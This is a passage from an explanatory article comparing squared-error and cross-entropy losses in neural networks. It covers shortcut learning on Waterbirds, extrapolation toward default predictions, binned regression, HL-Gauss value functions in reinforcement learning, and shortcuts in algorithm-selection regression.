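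Networks trained with squared error do make different mistakes from networks trained with other losses. When two networks both misclassified an image, they were more likely to choose the same wrong class if they had trained with the same loss, and the squared-error networks did not resemble those trained with any other loss. Even when eight networks per loss voted on each image, the cross-entropy and squared-error votes disagreed on 11.5% of the images. Networks trained with the two losses can therefore have similar average accuracy but differ in many individual predictions, and some of those differences could involve shortcuts.

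### Unfamiliar inputs

A network can also fail on new data by falling back on a default answer. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is usually close to the best guess based on the training labels alone, without seeing the input. They observed this on eight datasets with cross-entropy, squared error and a third loss for regression.

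If a proportion p of the training labels are +1, the best constant logit is log(p/(1 − p)) under cross-entropy and 2p − 1 under squared error. These are the first section's formulas for the ideal classifier, with the overall proportion p in place of the probability for a particular input. In Waterbirds, 1,113 of the 4,795 training photographs show waterbirds, so p is 0.23. The best constant is therefore −1.20 under cross-entropy and −0.54 under squared error. Both are negative, so the prediction is "landbird" under either loss.

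Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the network's internal features. Features of familiar inputs line up with the directions that the weights amplify. Features of unfamiliar inputs line up less well, so they shrink from layer to layer until the output depends mostly on the network's bias terms, the constants added at each layer. Together, these constants produce roughly the best constant guess.

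Following a shortcut differs from falling back on a default because the prediction still depends on the input. A network trained on Waterbirds has seen both forests and lakes, so each background is familiar even when it appears with an unusual bird. Falling back on the default, landbird, would make the network misclassify waterbirds on land, as would following the background. Only following the background would make it misclassify landbirds on water. In the group results from Lim and colleagues, the network misclassified far more landbirds on water than on land, which the default can't explain.

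Kang and colleagues describe one exception that may involve a shortcut. A network trained to estimate age from photographs of faces predicted higher ages as they added speckled noise, so its predictions moved away from the constant. They suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. It was trained with the third loss, in which the network predicts both a value and its uncertainty, and the squared error counts for less when the predicted uncertainty is high.

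Their study isn't a clean comparison of the losses either. The squared-error networks predicted rewards instead of labels: +1 for choosing the correct class, −4 for choosing a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the best constant guess for choosing any class is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5,

which is worse than the 0 for declining. As images became stranger, these networks declined more often, while ordinary cross-entropy classifiers almost never did. The targets explain this difference. A network trained with squared error on ordinary class labels would have no reason to decline.

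### Cutting a real-valued target into bins

For real-valued targets, cross-entropy is usually the loss claimed to have an advantage. Practitioners often divide the target's range into bins, train a classifier to predict the bin, and convert its output to a number by averaging the bin values, weighted by their predicted probabilities. This has improved results in tasks such as estimating age and colouring black-and-white images. The improvement is surprising because ordinary cross-entropy ignores the order of the bins, so it penalizes predicting a neighbouring bin as much as predicting a distant one.

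Stewart, Bach and colleagues (2022), in *Regression as Classification*, look for an explanation in the features that networks learn under each formulation. They study networks with a single number x as input and one hidden layer of ReLU units. After rescaling, each hidden unit is zero on one side of a point c and increases linearly on the other. The network's output is therefore made of straight segments that meet at kinks, and the features it has learned are the positions c of these kinks.

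They compare two simplified problems based on where gradient training is known to end up. For regression, the network has the smallest total output weight that fits every target exactly. For classification, it has the smallest total output weight that gives the correct bin a margin of at least 1 over every other bin. Their Theorem 6.1 states that each problem has an optimal solution with kinks only at certain training points:

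- For regression, these are the first and last points and any point where the line through the data changes slope.
- For classification, they are the first and last points and any point whose bin differs from that of a neighbour.

If the target is |x| for x between −1 and 1, the regression solution needs kinks only at −1, 0 and 1 (provided 0 is a training point). With classification into many bins, the label changes all along both slopes, so the solution can have kinks almost everywhere.

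To test whether this affects training, Stewart and colleagues used a target made of two large triangles and two small ones, with 250 training points and 50 bins. The theorem allows kinks at 18 points for regression and 230 for classification. They trained each kind of network from 30 random initializations. The average error on new data was 0.046 for regression and 0.012 for classification, and even the best regression network did worse than the worst classification network. The regression network had 10,000 hidden units, compared with 500 for the classifier, so a lack of capacity can't explain the result. In the worst regression run, the kinks gathered at the peaks of the large triangles, and the network missed the small ones.

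This task has only one input, so it can't contain a shortcut. But it shows that a network trained with squared error can learn the stronger pattern in its data and get stuck before learning the weaker one. This can't happen in the linear theory of squared error, where the network eventually learns every direction that matters for the targets. The effect may not extend far beyond this setting, since deeper networks trained with squared error didn't get stuck on the same task.

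### Value functions in reinforcement learning

Binning helps most in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Many agents use a value function, a network that predicts the total future reward from an action. Its training targets are unreliable because they combine an observed reward with the network's own prediction for the next step, which changes as the network learns.

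In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) replaced squared error with cross-entropy on bins in several existing systems. Their preferred method, HL-Gauss, replaces each target number with a bell curve centred on it and gives every bin the probability under its part of the curve. Neighbouring bins therefore also get some probability, which restores some of the information about the bins' order. Scores improved by about 30% on Atari games with one type of network and by 67% in a simulated robot task. In one test with many variants of the same game, larger networks did much worse than smaller ones with squared error but slightly better with HL-Gauss. The paper also lists a 70% improvement in chess, but that comparison was with another form of cross-entropy.

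In one of their tests, keeping squared error but computing the prediction from bin probabilities gave no improvement, so the loss itself matters. But cross-entropy alone was not sufficient. In another test, where agents learned while playing Atari, a simpler cross-entropy method that divides each target between the two nearest bins did worse than squared error.

Smoothed targets also remove the property of cross-entropy that Puli and colleagues blame for shortcut learning. With the usual settings and a target at the centre of a bin, HL-Gauss gives that bin a probability of about 0.49 and each neighbour about 0.23. The loss is lowest when the network predicts exactly these probabilities, with the central logit about 0.77 above its neighbours, and greater confidence would raise it. HL-Gauss is thus more like the losses that limit confidence than like cross-entropy on class labels, so its success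 doesn't contradict the case against that form of cross-entropy.

The proposed reasons for the advantage mostly concern noise and stability:

- Noisy targets. When Farebrother and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, scores fell more slowly with HL-Gauss than with squared error. They also report that HL-Gauss was better when the games sometimes repeated the previous action at random, and about equal when they didn't. (A figure caption in the paper gives the opposite result, but the main text fits the noise explanation.)
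- Bounded gradients. *XQC* (2025) proves that the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits can't exceed a fixed size, whereas that of squared error grows with the error. Under its assumptions, there is also a limit on how unevenly curved the cross-entropy loss can be, which makes it easier to minimize. No such limit exists for squared error.
- A better goal. Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a small average absolute error guarantees better decisions than a small average squared error does, and that cross-entropy is closer to the former. In their experiments with linear models, cross-entropy could outperform squared error.

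Bounded gradients limit the influence of very large errors, which helps in reinforcement learning, where such errors may come from noisy targets, but could make a shortcut harder to unlearn. In Waterbirds, large errors come mainly from the minority group, and they are the best evidence that the background is unreliable. Squared error gives them more weight than cross-entropy does, so it could help a classifier unlearn the shortcut, as long as the labels are correct. The advantage would be smaller with mislabelled images, as in CelebA.

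Binning also has the drawback that the designer must choose a range for the target in advance. According to *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unnecessarily wide range makes the bins coarse and can hurt training, so its method adjusts the range during training. *A Markov Decision Process for Variable Selection in Branch & Bound* (2025) applies HL-Gauss to a method for solving optimization problems, where the value function predicts the size of a search tree. Because that size can vary by several orders of magnitude, the paper centres the bins on powers of two.

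None of this work tested whether a value function relied on a shortcut. As with class labels, the two formulations would make almost the same predictions given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Both would predict the average target for each input, apart from small errors due to the bins.

### A shortcut in a regression task

In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) measured shortcut use with a real-valued target but didn't compare losses. They trained a model to predict how likely one optimization algorithm is to beat another on a given problem. Both algorithms search for the lowest value of a function and use only the order of the values they find. A transformation that stretches the values unevenly but keeps their order doesn't change how either algorithm behaves, so the correct prediction stays the same.

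The model's input was 59 measurements of each problem. The transformation can change 23 of them but not the other 36, which depend only on the positions of sampled points or the order of their values. Tanaka and colleagues trained the model on 2,400 problems and tested it on 240 others, before and after the transformation. They scored it by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average target.

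| Measurements used | Original test problems | Transformed test problems |
|---|---|---|
| All 59 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Only the 36 unchanged ones | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The model with all 59 measurements did worse on the transformed problems than the model with only 36 of them, because it had relied on measurements whose link to the target no longer held. With four other random transformations, its R² was between −0.04 and 0.13.

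The model was RealMLP, a neural network for tabular data, with its default settings. Squared error is the usual loss for this kind of regression, so the study is probably an example of shortcut learning under squared error. But Tanaka and colleagues were not investigating the loss. They got the same result with two decision-tree methods, which suggests that the cause lies mostly in the data.

When Tanaka and colleagues computed all 59 measurements from the ranks of the values instead of the values themselves, R² was 0.66 on both the original and the transformed problems. Giving the model both versions of the measurements raised R² to about 0.85 on the original problems, but R² was at most 0.25 on the transformed ones. The unreliable value-based measurements contained information about the target that the rank-based ones lacked, so ignoring them would have increased the model's error on data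 like the training set. As with the noisy version of Colored MNIST, another loss that rewards accurate predictions on the same data would probably encourage the same reliance. Changing the data worked better, since adding a transformed copy of each training problem raised R² for the model with both versions to 0.69 on problems altered by other kinds of transformation.
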